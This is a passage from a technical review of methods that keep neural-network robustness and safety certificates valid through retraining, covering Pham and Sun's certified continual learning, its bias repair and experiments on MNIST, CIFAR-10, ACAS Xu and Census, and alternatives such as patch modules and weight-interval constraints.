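- For every step t, if the values v satisfy φₜ₋₁, then fₜ(v) satisfies φₜ.
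- Every output that satisfies φₙ has the required property.

Any input in the region satisfies φ₀, so its values after the first step satisfy φ₁, and so on up to the output. An outside party can therefore check the property one step at a time without repeating the original verification.

The definition allows constraints of any form, but Pham and Sun's software stores an interval certificate, which contains DeepPoly's concrete lower and upper bounds for every neuron and omits its symbolic bounds.

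The network for the digits 0 and 1 has four affine layers and three ReLU layers, so each of its certificates consists of eight constraints, φ₀ to φ₇. The first, φ₀, is a box with ε = 0.01 around one sample. For one image of a 1, φ₇ bounds the score for 0 between −3.6951 and −3.4523 and the score for 1 between 2.5819 and 2.7624, so the score for 1 is higher by at least 6.03.

A second example comes from ACAS Xu, a family of small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five output scores, one for "no conflict" and four for weak and strong turns to the left and right. Property 3, one of the standard test properties, requires that the network never advise "no conflict" for inputs in a given box. Unlike local robustness, it rules out one label without specifying which of the others the network should choose.

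### Copying the network and sampling the regions

If engineers add no neurons, the new network starts as an exact copy of the old one. Otherwise, the method copies the old neurons and gives the new ones random weights, with no connections from new neurons to old ones. The new neurons have no stored intervals.

The method then draws a few inputs at random from the region of each certificate and labels them with the old network. Pham and Sun draw ten per certificate for the digit network (250 in total for its 25 certificates) and five for an ACAS Xu network. All ten samples around a certified digit get the same label, as the proof guarantees. Labels in the region of property 3 can differ, but none is "no conflict".

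Pham and Sun use few samples because the samples do not resemble real data, and training on many of them could change the network's behaviour in unexpected ways. But the next step needs these samples, because it penalises changes only at training inputs inside a certified region. A new image of a 2 or 3 will almost never fall inside one, since it would have to match an old image of a 0 or 1 to within 0.01 in every pixel.

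### Two penalties during training

Let θ be the current weights and biases, θ₀ the old ones, and xⱼ the training inputs, including the drawn samples. When engineers have added neurons, Pham and Sun minimise

cross-entropy loss + α · Σᵢ Σⱼ ρ(xⱼ, Φᵢ) + β · Σₚ (θ(p) − θ₀(p))².

The cross-entropy loss is the usual measure of classification error. The second term sums a penalty ρ over all certificates Φᵢ and inputs xⱼ, and the third is a sum over every old weight and bias p. In the experiments, the constants α and β were both 0.001. If the network has no new neurons, the third term disappears.

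The penalty ρ is 0 when the input lies outside the certificate's region. Inside it, ρ compares the value v of each neuron with its stored interval [l, u] and adds up

- 0, if l ≤ v ≤ u,
- (v − (l + u)/2)², otherwise.

Suppose a neuron has the stored interval [0, 3]. A value of 2.9 has no penalty, while a value of 3.2 has a penalty of (3.2 − 1.5)² = 2.89. The penalty jumps at the edge of the interval because it is the squared distance to the midpoint, 1.5. Gradient descent uses only the slope of the penalty, which pushes an outside value back towards 1.5 and is zero once the value is inside the interval.

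DeepPoly's intervals suit this purpose well because they hold for every input in the region, so the old network's values at all the drawn samples lie inside them and the penalty starts at zero. But the penalty tests only a few points. In the digit example, ten samples represent a box with 784 dimensions, and the network could mislabel another point in the box without affecting the loss. The third term doesn't guarantee robustness either, since it penalizes changes to old weights but sets no limit on them.

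### Checking the certificates and verifying again

After training, the method checks whether each certificate still meets its conditions. Take an affine neuron w·z + b, where z is the vector of values in the previous layer. Let m and M be the smallest and largest values of w·z when each entry of z may lie anywhere in its stored interval. Interval propagation gives both numbers. If the neuron's own stored interval is [l, u], it passes when

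l ≤ m + b and M + b ≤ u.

ReLU steps have no weights, and DeepPoly computes a ReLU's output bounds directly from its input bounds, so these steps pass as long as the stored intervals stay the same.

The whole check uses each weight twice, so for an ACAS Xu network, which has 13,000 weights, it takes 26,000 multiplications. DeepPoly takes up to about five million, by the earlier estimate. If every neuron passes and φₙ still implies the property, the property holds for the new weights, however much they have changed.

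In an enlarged network, φₙ has no intervals for the new output scores, so the verifier still has to bound the margins over the new classes.

When a certificate fails the check, the method runs the verifier again for the same property. If the new proof succeeds, its intervals replace the old ones. Otherwise, the method tries to repair the network.

### Shifting a bias into the allowed range

The ideal repair would be the smallest total change to the weights and biases that makes every neuron pass for every certificate. Pham and Sun consider finding it too hard in practice, so they repair one neuron at a time, usually by changing only its bias. They call this step model clipping.

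Solving the two inequalities of the check for b gives the allowed range:

l − m ≤ b ≤ u − M.

If the range is not empty, the method sets b to the midpoint of the range. This repair cannot affect any other neuron's check, because later neurons take their inputs from the stored intervals, not from the repaired neuron's actual values.

For example, x₄ = x₁ − x₂ in the twelve-neuron network has the stored interval [−2, 2]. Suppose retraining changes the formula to 0.8x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.5. With both inputs between −1 and 1, the weighted sum ranges from −1.7 to 1.7, so x₄ can reach 2.2 and fails the check. To pass, the bias must lie between −2 + 1.7 = −0.3 and 2 − 1.7 = 0.3. The method changes it from 0.5 to 0, the midpoint of that range, although 0.3 would be enough. Choosing the midpoint leaves room for later changes but always moves a failing bias further than necessary.

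The allowed range is empty when l − m is greater than u − M, which is the same as

M − m > u − l.

The left side is the spread of the weighted sum, and the right side is the width of the stored interval. The bias appears on neither side because changing it shifts the neuron's range without making it narrower. If the new formula for x₄ were 1.1x₁ − x₂, the spread would be 4.2 and the stored width 4, so no bias could make the range fit inside the stored interval.

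When there are several certificates, each neuron's bias has to satisfy all of them. The algorithm adds the certificates one by one and intersects the bias ranges they allow. If the intersection is empty for some neuron, the algorithm discards the certificate it was adding and undoes the bias changes made for that certificate, so the result can depend on the order in which certificates are added. Pham and Sun note that changing the weights could also repair a neuron. Smaller weights would reduce the spread, but their published algorithm adjusts only biases.

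### Widening the intervals by Craig interpolation

If no bias fits, the stored interval may be narrower than the property requires. To find out how far it can be widened, Pham and Sun use Craig interpolation, a technique from logic. When a formula P implies a formula Q, a Craig interpolant is a formula C such that P implies C, C implies Q, and C uses only variables that occur in both P and Q. C can be weaker than P and still imply Q.

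The method starts at the output, where P is the last constraint φₙ and Q is the property. The logic solver MathSAT finds C, usually as a set of linear inequalities. The method then widens the intervals in limited steps, as far as C allows. It raises an upper bound u to u + K|u| or lowers a lower bound l to l − K|l|, with K = 1 by default. Larger steps would let the bias shift further, but this could reduce the network's accuracy more.

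In principle, the method can continue backwards through the layers, using DeepPoly's linear bounds for nonlinear steps. Pham and Sun stop at the output layer and treat only the neurons that matter for the property, again to protect accuracy. Intervals are also easiest to widen at the output, because widening a hidden neuron's interval helps that neuron pass but gives the next layer a larger range of inputs to handle.

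### The ACAS Xu repair

One ACAS Xu network in Pham and Sun's experiments needed this repair. They retrained it, without adding neurons, on inputs from the region of another property that requires the opposite, after which property 3 no longer held. Here y₀ is the "no conflict" score, and y₁ to y₄ are the other scores. The table gives Pham and Sun's stored intervals and limits on each bias, and the widths and spreads calculated from them.

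| Score | Stored interval | Stored width | Spread after retraining | Bias must be at least | Bias must be at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₀ | [−3.3497, 1.7532] | 5.10 | 6.11 | −0.1272 | −1.1367 |
| y₁ | [−5.6635, −4.7525] | 0.91 | 3.96 | 0.6206 | −2.4329 |
| y₂ | [2.0411, 2.3862] | 0.35 | 1.73 | 1.3362 | −0.0455 |
| y₃ | [0.4508, 1.9311] | 1.48 | 1.98 | 0.6066 | 0.1117 |
| y₄ | [1.1933, 4.2636] | 3.07 | 3.81 | 0.9983 | 0.2636 |

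In every row the lower limit exceeds the upper limit, so no bias restores any of the five intervals.

The old proof depended on y₂, the only score whose stored lower bound is above the stored upper bound of y₀. MathSAT accordingly returned the interpolant

y₂ ≥ y₀ + 0.2880.

This inequality still holds if y₂ rises or y₀ falls. The method therefore raised the upper bound of y₂ from 2.3862 to 4.7724 and lowered the lower bound of y₀ from −3.3497 to −6.6994. The bias of y₀ could then lie between −3.4769 and −1.1367, and that of y₂ between 1.3362 and 2.3407. The midpoints are about −2.31 and 1.84.

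With these biases, y₀ is at most 0.58 and y₂ is at least 2.54, provided that the last hidden layer's values stay within their stored intervals. The other three scores still fall outside their stored intervals, but this doesn't affect property 3, because "no conflict" (y₀) cannot win if y₂ is always higher.

Pham and Sun report that the repaired network satisfies property 3 and that its accuracy fell from 86.2% to 85.2%. Some loss is unsurprising, because a bias affects the score for every input, including those outside the region of property 3.

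### Why an unchanged network can fail the check

The spreads in the table are all larger than the stored widths, in one case five times as large. Retraining may have enlarged some of them by changing the weights, but DeepPoly's intervals can produce the same pattern without retraining. The table below shows the check applied to the original twelve-neuron network, using the intervals Singh and colleagues computed for it.

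| Neuron | Stored interval | Range allowed by the previous layer's intervals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃, x₄ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | Pass |
| x₅, x₆ | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | Pass |
| x₇ | [0, 3] | [0, 4] | Fail |
| x₈ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | Pass |
| x₉ | [0, 3] | [0, 3] | Pass |
| x₁₀ | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | Pass |
| x₁₁ | [1, 5.5] | [1, 6] | Fail |
| x₁₂ | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | Pass |

All the stored intervals are correct for this network. Back-substitution gave the upper bound of 3 for x₇. The interval certificate includes this bound but not the relationship between x₅ and x₆ that justified it.

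A bias shift cannot help here either. For x₇, the bias would have to be at least 0 and at most −1, and for x₁₁, at least 1 and at most 0.5. These contradictory limits have the same form as those for the ACAS Xu network.

The second condition of the definition fails too, because the intervals for the two scores overlap. A certificate could store the margin instead of the two scores, with x₁₃ = x₉ + 1 as the last affine neuron. This would repair the end of the certificate but not the failure at x₇.

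In the ACAS Xu case, Pham and Sun do not give the spreads before retraining, so we can't separate the effect of the weight changes from that of the mismatch. Still, weight changes alone seem unlikely to explain why all five outputs have spreads wider than their stored intervals, with the spread of y₂ five times as wide. Since DeepPoly computed the stored intervals by back-substitution through six hidden layers, the mismatch probably accounts for much of the excess.

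The first affine layer has a different problem. Its inputs vary independently, so DeepPoly's intervals there are exactly those of interval propagation, and an unchanged neuron passes with no slack. If every input can change by up to ε, a neuron's spread is 2ε times the sum of its absolute weights. If retraining increases that sum for even one neuron, the neuron fails and no bias can repair it. The repair algorithm is slightly stricter still. It requires the lower limit on the bias to be strictly below the upper one, which rules out even an unchanged first-layer neuron because its two limits are equal.

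### What an interval certificate can prove

The mismatch reflects a general limit. An interval certificate that meets both conditions exists only if ordinary interval propagation can prove the property.

Suppose interval propagation and a valid certificate start from the same input box. At each step, interval propagation computes the smallest box that contains every possible result for the previous box. The certificate's box must also contain all those results, so it can't be smaller. By induction, the output box from interval propagation lies inside the certificate's output box, φₙ. If φₙ is small enough to imply the property, so is the box from interval propagation. Conversely, when interval propagation proves the property, its intervals form a valid certificate.

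A retrained network can therefore pass the full check only if interval propagation, run from scratch on the new weights, would also prove the property. That run would take about as much computation as the check. The stored intervals do, however, make it possible to check the layers in parallel and to see where a proof breaks.

Interval propagation can prove the label in the twelve-neuron network once the margin is written as a single expression, so a valid interval certificate exists, but DeepPoly's tighter intervals do not form one. Storing the looser intervals would solve the problem for this network, but not for properties that only back-substitution can prove. These may be the majority for ordinary networks. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Das and colleagues tested, DeepZ proved about four times as many queries as intervals did.

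Networks trained with interval bounds are better suited to the check. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measures how tight such bounds are by dividing the width of the tightest possible output box by the width that interval propagation gives. In the first layers of the example, x₃ + x₄ equals 2x₁ and has a width of 4, but adding the intervals gives a width of 8, so the ratio is 0.5. For networks without ReLUs whose weights meet certain conditions, a small training step that reduces the extra interval-based loss due to perturbations never reduces this ratio. Pham and Sun's training is not designed to have this effect, because its penalty acts on neurons' values at individual samples rather than on their spread across the region.

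### Certificates that keep more information

The definition allows certificates to store constraints other than intervals. In the twelve-neuron network, a certificate could also store the relationship that kPoly uses, |x₃| + |x₄| ≤ 2, which implies x₅ + x₆ ≤ 2. If the certificate stores this second inequality for the next layer, x₇ passes with some margin. But checking such constraints takes more than simple arithmetic on each neuron, and the bias formula no longer applies directly.

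Another solution is to keep a box at a single layer and prove the property from there. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021) did this in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* to reuse proofs across different perturbations of an image. They take the zonotope that DeepZ computes at a middle layer and enclose it in a box. The box discards relationships between neurons, so the verifier may fail to prove the property from it. They run the verifier from the box to the output, use binary search to find a scale at which the proof succeeds, and then store the box. Any later query whose values at that layer fall inside the box needs no further analysis.

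This approach avoids the problem at x₇. Suppose the stored box lets x₅ and x₆ each range from 0 to 2. DeepPoly can start from this box and prove that the margin is at least 1, without needing x₇ to stay below 3. If retraining changes only the first affine layer, DeepPoly only has to check that x₅ and x₆ still stay in the box. If the later weights change too, it also has to repeat the proof from the box to the output.

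When one layer fails, Cheng and Yan replace its stored set with a larger one. They carry the larger set forward until the result fits inside a later stored set, from which the old proof can continue. If it never fits, the verifier must check whether the added values can lead to an unsafe output. If the first layer is the one that failed, this may mean verifying the whole network again.

### Where the guarantee comes from

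Pham and Sun's soundness theorem states that every certificate remaining after the bias repairs is valid. The proof is short because the algorithm keeps a certificate only if every layer meets its condition. The reasoning is correct for properties of the old outputs, but the algorithm is likely to keep few DeepPoly certificates, because it discards a certificate if even one neuron's spread is too large.

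The theorem also does not cover the ACAS Xu repair as described. The new biases guarantee that y₂ exceeds y₀ only if the last hidden layer stays within its stored intervals. Retraining could change the weights in all the earlier layers, and the published calculation covers only the last layer. A verifier would have to analyse the complete repaired network to prove property 3.

In most cases, then, the guarantee must come from re-verification. DeepPoly's proof is sound because it uses the symbolic bounds, even when the intervals it produces would fail the layer-by-layer check. But someone who receives only those intervals cannot confirm the proof as the definition intends and would have to run a verifier themselves.

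The mismatch does not make the method accept false properties, as long as it relies only on a complete check or a new proof. If the check fails on a network that is still robust, the only result is an unnecessary run of the verifier. Bias repairs need more care because each one changes the network for all its properties. A property proved before the repair needs a new proof unless its certificate passes every layer of the check.

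Repeating the proofs takes little time for an ACAS Xu network, but Pham and Sun acknowledge that larger networks are harder. Drawing samples and adding penalties scale as easily as ordinary training, while verification has the same limits on network size as any other use of the verifier.

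## Results of retraining under certificates

Pham and Sun tested their method on 45 networks: 42 for ACAS Xu and one each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Census, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The full method preserved all 102 properties they had verified before retraining. But ordinary retraining with a few synthetic samples preserved 101 of them, so the experiments provide little evidence that the method's heavier steps help.

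### One retraining

For MNIST, Pham and Sun trained a network with three hidden layers of 25 neurons each on the digits 0 to 4. Before retraining it on 5 to 9, they doubled each hidden layer to 50 neurons and added five output scores. They used the same design for CIFAR-10, training on five classes and then on the other five, and enlarging the hidden layers from 250 neurons to 500.

DeepPoly was used to certify each first network on 25 randomly chosen test images, with ε = 0.01 for MNIST and ε = 0.001 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 value was smaller because that network was less accurate and less robust. It reached 65.3% accuracy on its five classes, compared with 98.8% for the MNIST network.

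They then compared five ways of retraining:

- Ordinary retraining uses only images of the new classes.
- The synthetic variant adds ten random inputs from each certified region, 250 in total.
- The old-data variant instead adds 20% of the original training images, about 5,000 for CIFAR-10.
- The full method uses the synthetic samples, the penalties during training and, where necessary, re-verification and bias repair.
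- The last variant combines the full method with the old data.

The table gives the number of certificates kept, out of 25, and the accuracy on all ten classes. A certificate counts as kept if the property still holds after retraining, even if a new proof has replaced the old intervals.

| Retraining | MNIST certificates | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 certificates | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
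| Ordinary | 0 | 46.9% | 0 | 37.0% |
| With synthetic samples | 25 | 75.3% | 25 | 29.6% |
| With old data | 23 | 93.0% | 4 | 46.8% |
| Full method | 25 | 74.7% | 25 | 33.0% |
| Full method with old data | 25 | 93.2% | 25 | 39.8% |

Ordinary retraining probably lost every certificate because the networks no longer classified any of the old digits correctly. The digits 5 to 9 make up 48.6% of the MNIST test set, so a network that classified nearly all of them correctly and none of the old digits would reach about 46.9% accuracy. Such a network would mislabel even the unperturbed images at the centres of the certified regions, so no verifier could prove it robust there.

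Forgetting also explains why the full method was less accurate than ordinary retraining on CIFAR-10. According to Pham and Sun, the ordinarily retrained network scored higher only because it completely forgot the old classes. The new classes make up half of the test set, so an overall accuracy of 37.0% could mean 74% on the new classes and 0% on the old ones.

The variants differed less on the other two datasets. Ordinary retraining preserved property 3 in 37 of the 42 ACAS Xu networks, while retraining with old data added and the full method each preserved it in all 42. Average accuracy stayed between 89.3% and 90.8%. The ten Census fairness properties required that changing only a person's gender not change the label. All five variants preserved all ten, with accuracies from 81.9% to 84.1%. Pham and Sun attribute the good results on both datasets to the similarity between the new and old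 data.

### Which steps preserved the certificates

Most of the accuracy gain seems to have come from the synthetic samples. With ε at 0.01 or less, each sample is almost a copy of the test image at the centre of its region. The synthetic variant therefore amounts to keeping 25 old images and training on ten near-copies of each. This would explain why it raised MNIST accuracy by 28 points without using any of the original training data.

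It also explains why 250 synthetic samples preserved more certificates than thousands of old training images did. As Pham and Sun point out, the old images rarely fall inside a certified region, so they help the network recognise the old classes in general, but not necessarily the 25 certified images. Pham and Sun did not test retraining on those 25 images unperturbed, which would have been useful, so it is unclear whether sampling the region works better than training on its centre alone.

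The full method preserved only one property that the synthetic variant did not, in an ACAS Xu network. The differences in accuracy were small and inconsistent. The full method scored 0.6 points lower than the synthetic variant on MNIST, 3.4 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 points lower on Census.

Only one of the 45 networks, the ACAS Xu network from the previous section, needed bias repair. Pham and Sun also repaired it with larger values of K, which controls how far the stored intervals widen. Accuracy fell steeply as K rose to 3, then levelled off. They expect that networks would need repair much more often without synthetic samples, but they did not test the other steps without these samples.

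The reported results also don't include how often a certificate passed the layer-by-layer check without re-verification. Since DeepPoly's intervals can fail that check even on an unchanged network, most of the preserved properties probably needed new proofs.

### Four retrainings in a row

Pham and Sun also split each dataset into five groups of two classes. They trained a network on the first group, certified it on 25 test images, and retrained it on the other four groups in turn. Before each retraining, they added two output scores and widened every hidden layer by 10 neurons for MNIST and 100 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the results after the fourth retraining.

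| Retraining | MNIST certificates | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 certificates | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 19.5% | 0 | 17.4% |
| With synthetic samples | 25 | 33.4% | 25 | 19.5% |
| With old data | 25 | 90.1% | 8 | 45.8% |
| Full method | 25 | 34.2% | 25 | 18.2% |
| Full method with old data | 25 | 89.5% | 25 | 33.8% |

With the full method, all 25 MNIST certificates survived every retraining, while accuracy fell from 100% to 91.1%, 60.1%, 44.8% and finally 34.2%. The accuracy on individual digits shows how both can be true:

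| Digits | Role in the last retraining | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Synthetic samples around 25 certified images | 64.4% and 78.1% |
| 2 to 7 | No certificates and no training data | 0.0% |
| 8 and 9 | New training data | 95.2% and 96.9% |

All 25 certificates concern images of 0 or 1. They don't constrain how the network labels a 2 or a 7, so it could lose its ability to recognize those digits while every certificate still holds.

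The certificates also do not show that the network still recognises 0 and 1 in general. Its final accuracy on all test images of these two digits was about 72%. The 25 certified images are not typical of that set, because every retraining included near-copies of them. If they were typical, the chance of the network classifying all 25 correctly would be about 1 in 4,000.

On CIFAR-10, the full method kept all 25 certificates, while ordinary retraining kept none. The full method's final accuracy was only slightly higher, at 18.2% compared with 17.4%.

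Pham and Sun expect less forgetting in real applications, because new training data may come with new properties to certify. Certificates for the digits 2 to 7 would have supplied synthetic samples of those digits too. All the certificates in these runs came from the first network, so the experiment did not test this expectation. More certificates would also place more constraints on each retraining.

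### The effect of old data

Keeping 20% of the old data prevented most of the forgetting on MNIST. With that data, the full method ended at 89.5% accuracy instead of 34.2%, and its accuracy on individual digits ranged from 74.8% for 5 to 97.9% for 1.

But retraining with old data alone also ended with all 25 certificates, and with slightly higher accuracy, 90.1%. The full method's advantage on MNIST was in the earlier stages. With old data alone, the number of certificates fell from 25 to 22, then went to 24, 24 and 25. A lost certificate can return because each retraining moves the margins in either direction. DeepPoly may also fail to prove a property that is still true, then succeed on the next set of weights. Even a temporary loss could matter if the network is in use throughout these stages.

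On CIFAR-10, keeping the certificates clearly lowered accuracy. The full method with old data ended at 33.8% accuracy, compared with 45.8% for old data alone. It kept 17 more certificates but misclassified 1,200 more of the 10,000 test images. The accuracy gap was already 7 points after a single retraining on all five remaining classes.

Pham and Sun attribute this loss to the penalty, which restricts how the weights can change. Their explanation is plausible, but the full method also adds synthetic samples, and they did not test old data with synthetic samples alone. Without old data, adding the penalties to the synthetic samples changed the final CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 1.3 points.

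### Training time and stated limits

The method added little training time. Pham and Sun ran everything on a six-core processor without a graphics card.

| Retraining | ACAS Xu | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Census |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 min 17 s | 1 min 12 s | 7 min 26 s | 3 s |
| With synthetic samples | 1 min 19 s | 1 min 11 s | 7 min 35 s | 2 s |
| With old data | 1 min 29 s | 1 min 23 s | 8 min 39 s | 4 s |
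| Full method | 1 min 24 s | 1 min 13 s | 7 min 57 s | 3 s |
| Full method with old data | 1 min 32 s | 1 min 24 s | 9 min 7 s | 4 s |

On CIFAR-10, the full method took 7% longer than ordinary retraining. Old data added more time than the certificates did, because it contains far more samples. Pham and Sun call the overhead negligible, but they give no separate time for re-verification, the step they say limits the method to small networks.

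They also acknowledge that accuracy may decline over repeated retrainings, as certificates accumulate and the new data differ more from the old. In an extreme case, the old and new requirements could contradict each other. If accuracy falls too low or a certificate cannot be repaired, they advise training a new network from scratch, after which engineers would have to prove every property again.

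### What 25 certificates can show

Each proof is valid, no matter how few there are. When engineers have a fixed list of properties that must hold, as with ACAS Xu, preserving all of them is the right goal. That goal suits local robustness around randomly chosen images less well, because those images usually represent many others that nobody has checked.

A sample of 25 gives only a rough estimate for those other images. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, use Hoeffding's inequality to allow for this kind of error. For a success rate measured on N random samples, the true rate is, with 95% confidence, no more than

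√(ln 20 / (2N))

below the measured one. For N = 25 this is 24 percentage points, so even a perfect score would guarantee a true rate of only about 76%. An exact calculation for a perfect score gives 89%. With 10,000 images per network, as in the benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, the allowance shrinks to 1.2 points.

Even these estimates would be too optimistic. The inequality assumes that the samples played no part in training, but the synthetic samples used in retraining came from the regions around the same 25 images. A better test would certify a second set of old images before retraining, leave them out of the synthetic data, and count how many remained robust.

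The small radii also limit what the proofs cover. Pixel brightness has 255 steps between 0 and 1, so ε = 0.01 lets each MNIST pixel change by two whole steps in either direction, while the CIFAR-10 radius of ε = 0.001 is smaller than one step. A retrained network therefore has to do little more than still label the original image correctly to keep a CIFAR-10 certificate. Larger regions would be a harder test because ten samples would represent them less well and DeepPoly's bounds would be looser.

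The networks were small, with 150 hidden neurons for MNIST and 1,500 for CIFAR-10 after one retraining. Both were fully connected, so the results may not carry over to the convolutional networks that engineers normally use for images.

Pham and Sun give a single result for each variant on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with no measure of the variation between training runs, which was large in Le and Cao's experiments. Chance could easily explain the difference between 23 and 25 certificates on MNIST, but it is a much less likely explanation for the difference between 4 and 25 on CIFAR-10, especially since the four later retrainings showed the same pattern. Le and Cao recommend verifying networks on large and diverse sets of inputs, including data not used in training.

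As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a replication. The closest later studies test other methods and measure different things. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certify a minimum accuracy on earlier tasks instead of the labels around chosen images. They split MNIST into five pairs of digits, as Pham and Sun did, but assign the digits to pairs at random and average the results over 100 runs.

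Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) come closer to the original question in *SHIELD*. After each new task, they measure certified accuracy (which they call verified accuracy) across the test sets of all the tasks so far. This would have exposed the forgotten digits in the five-stage MNIST run. They call theirs the first certifiably robust method for continual learning and do not cite Pham and Sun. But their main experiments are easier in one respect, because they use task-incremental learning, where the network never has to choose between old and new classes.

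## Other ways to keep a guarantee when a network changes

Certified continual learning allows the old weights to change, then checks or repeats every proof. Other methods limit the effects of a change or speed up the new proof. The table compares four approaches.

| Approach | What it guarantees | For which inputs | New neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch modules | Local robustness | Chosen perturbation regions | Yes, in separate small networks |
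| Safe regions of weights | A minimum average accuracy after any permitted update | A set of unperturbed samples | Not in the published methods |
| SHIELD | Local robustness, but only after a new proof | Regions around samples of earlier tasks | No |
| Reuse of earlier proofs | Whatever the verifier proves on the new network | The original regions | Not in the published tools |

### Patch modules

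Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, leave a trained network unchanged and attach a small extra network, or patch, for each perturbation region in which an attack has succeeded. At run time, the system checks whether the input lies in the region B(xᵢ, r) around a stored image xᵢ. If it does, the system adds the outputs of patch Pᵢ to the original scores:

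F(x) = N(x) + Pᵢ(x).

To train a patch, Chi and colleagues run DeepPoly on this combined network over the whole region. Let mⱼ be DeepPoly's lower bound on the margin of the correct class over class j. The loss is

Σⱼ max(0, −mⱼ).

Gradient descent reduces this loss by changing only the patch's weights. When the loss reaches zero, no margin can be negative anywhere in the region, which proves robustness except for exact ties.

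For the one-input network from earlier, DeepPoly's lower bound on the margin is −0.25, so the loss is 0.25. A patch that adds a constant c to the correct score raises the bound to c − 0.25. With c = 0.3, the bound is 0.05 and the loss is zero.

If the loss stays above zero, the method cuts the region in half along one input and trains the patch on both halves, because DeepPoly's bounds are tighter on smaller boxes. It chooses the input by multiplying each input's width by the loss's sensitivity to it.

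On MNIST, Chi and colleagues repaired between 50 and 1,000 regions in each of three networks, with r at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. Each patch was a single linear layer. Every repair succeeded, test accuracy did not fall, and the repairs took between 13 seconds and 21 minutes. REASSURE, an earlier provable repair method, also kept the networks' accuracy, but on the two fully connected networks it corrected at most 11% of the other adversarial examples in the same regions.

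The perfect success rate is not very surprising, because each patch runs only near one stored image whose correct label the engineers already know. The patch can add a large constant to that label's score. A system that returned the stored label for any input within distance r would give the same guarantee without a patch.

To protect an image outside the stored regions, the system takes the label the original network predicts and adds the patches of all stored images with that label. Chi and colleagues report that 93.4% of CIFAR-10 test images kept their correct label under attack with one network and 88.3% with another. The adversarial training method TRADES reached at most 6.7%.

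However, 93.4% and 88.3% are also the two networks' accuracies on unperturbed images. Chi and colleagues used the unperturbed image to choose the patches and kept the same patches while the attack changed its pixels. A deployed system would receive only the perturbed image. If the original network labelled a perturbed 7 as a 1, the system would add the patches for 1 and reinforce the mistake. Chi and colleagues suggest a separate sampling method to detect such inputs and recover the right class, but the defence would then depend on that method.

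The CIFAR-10 patches also come with no proof. They take the outputs of a late layer as input to save computation, and Chi and colleagues estimated the range of those outputs from attacked samples instead of computing sound bounds.

The method suits ACAS Xu better because each safety property applies to a fixed box of inputs, so the system can check whether an input lies in the box without knowing an unperturbed sample. Chi and colleagues provably repaired 35 networks that had violated property 2, another standard property, taking an average of 21 seconds per network. The repairs changed 0.0% of the labels on 5,000 test inputs. Each patch was as large as the original network.

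Old DeepPoly certificates stay valid wherever no patch runs. If a patched region overlaps a certified one, robustness in the certified region must be proved again. A new proof is also needed where two patches overlap, because Chi and colleagues train each patch with the original network alone, while the deployed system adds both.

### Safe regions of weights

Besides patching known problems, engineers can decide in advance which future changes to allow. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced InterContiNet, which gives each weight an interval instead of a single value.

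DeepPoly fixes the weights and lets the input vary, while InterContiNet fixes the input and lets each weight vary within an interval. If a weight lies in [0.9, 1.1] and the input is 2, their product lies in [1.8, 2.2]. Interval propagation carries these ranges through to the output scores. If the correct class's lowest score is above every other class's highest score, all networks with weights in these intervals label the sample correctly.

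Training on each task has two phases:

1. InterContiNet trains the centres of the intervals as ordinary weights.
2. It freezes the centres, makes the intervals as wide as possible, and shrinks them until they guarantee the required accuracy on the training data.

For the next task, every new interval must lie inside the old one, so the guarantee for the first task lasts through all later training. In one example, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on the first task, and Wołczyk and colleagues required the intervals to preserve 95% of that, so accuracy on that task's training data could never fall below about 90.5%.

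The experiments use MNIST and CIFAR-10, each split into five tasks of two classes. The table gives the average accuracy after the last task, over five runs. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to important weights, and learning without forgetting (LwF) trains the network to reproduce its old outputs on the new data.

| Method | MNIST, task given | MNIST, all classes | CIFAR-10, task given | CIFAR-10, all classes |
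|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.3% | 19.0% | 64.7% | 15.6% |
| EWC | 97.0% | 18.9% | 67.3% | 11.8% |
| LwF | 97.0% | 49.4% | 93.0% | 13.9% |
| InterContiNet | 98.9% | 40.7% | 72.6% | 19.1% |
| All data at once | 99.7% | 98.5% | 93.1% | 82.7% |

InterContiNet did well compared with other methods that keep no old data. But when the network had to choose among all ten classes, it was far less accurate than a network trained on all the data at once.

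Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues treat the choice of intervals as a separate optimisation problem. Together, the intervals form a box T in the space of weights. They look for the largest box around the current weights in which the average error on the old task never exceeds a limit δ. They call such a set a locally invariant domain. To find one, they use the objective

size of T + λ · (δ − bound on the worst average error in T),

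where interval propagation supplies the bound. The search alternates between adjusting the intervals to raise this objective and adjusting λ. If the bound exceeds δ, λ grows, which makes the next steps favour a smaller error over a larger box. Accuracy changes in jumps, so the search uses the probability that the network assigns to the correct class instead. The final certificate uses the true accuracy.

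After that, an update may come from any data and any training algorithm. If an update would move a weight with the interval [0.2, 0.5] to 0.7, the method sets the weight to 0.5. With several earlier tasks, each weight must stay within its intervals for all of them.

The largest box is often not the most useful, because the search tends to widen the intervals of weights that barely affect the output and almost freeze those that the next task needs. In one MNIST experiment with all classes, accuracy on the second task was 20%. It rose to 73% when Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used some second-task data to find the weights important for that task and froze the other 82.5%. Without second-task data, the best accuracy was 39%.

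The search takes little time on a small network. Training on two MNIST tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to find the box, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training and 70 for InterContiNet. Depth is a greater obstacle because interval bounds loosen at every layer, which may leave the early layers of a deep network almost no freedom to change. For CIFAR-10, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues updated only the classifier that takes a larger network's features as input.

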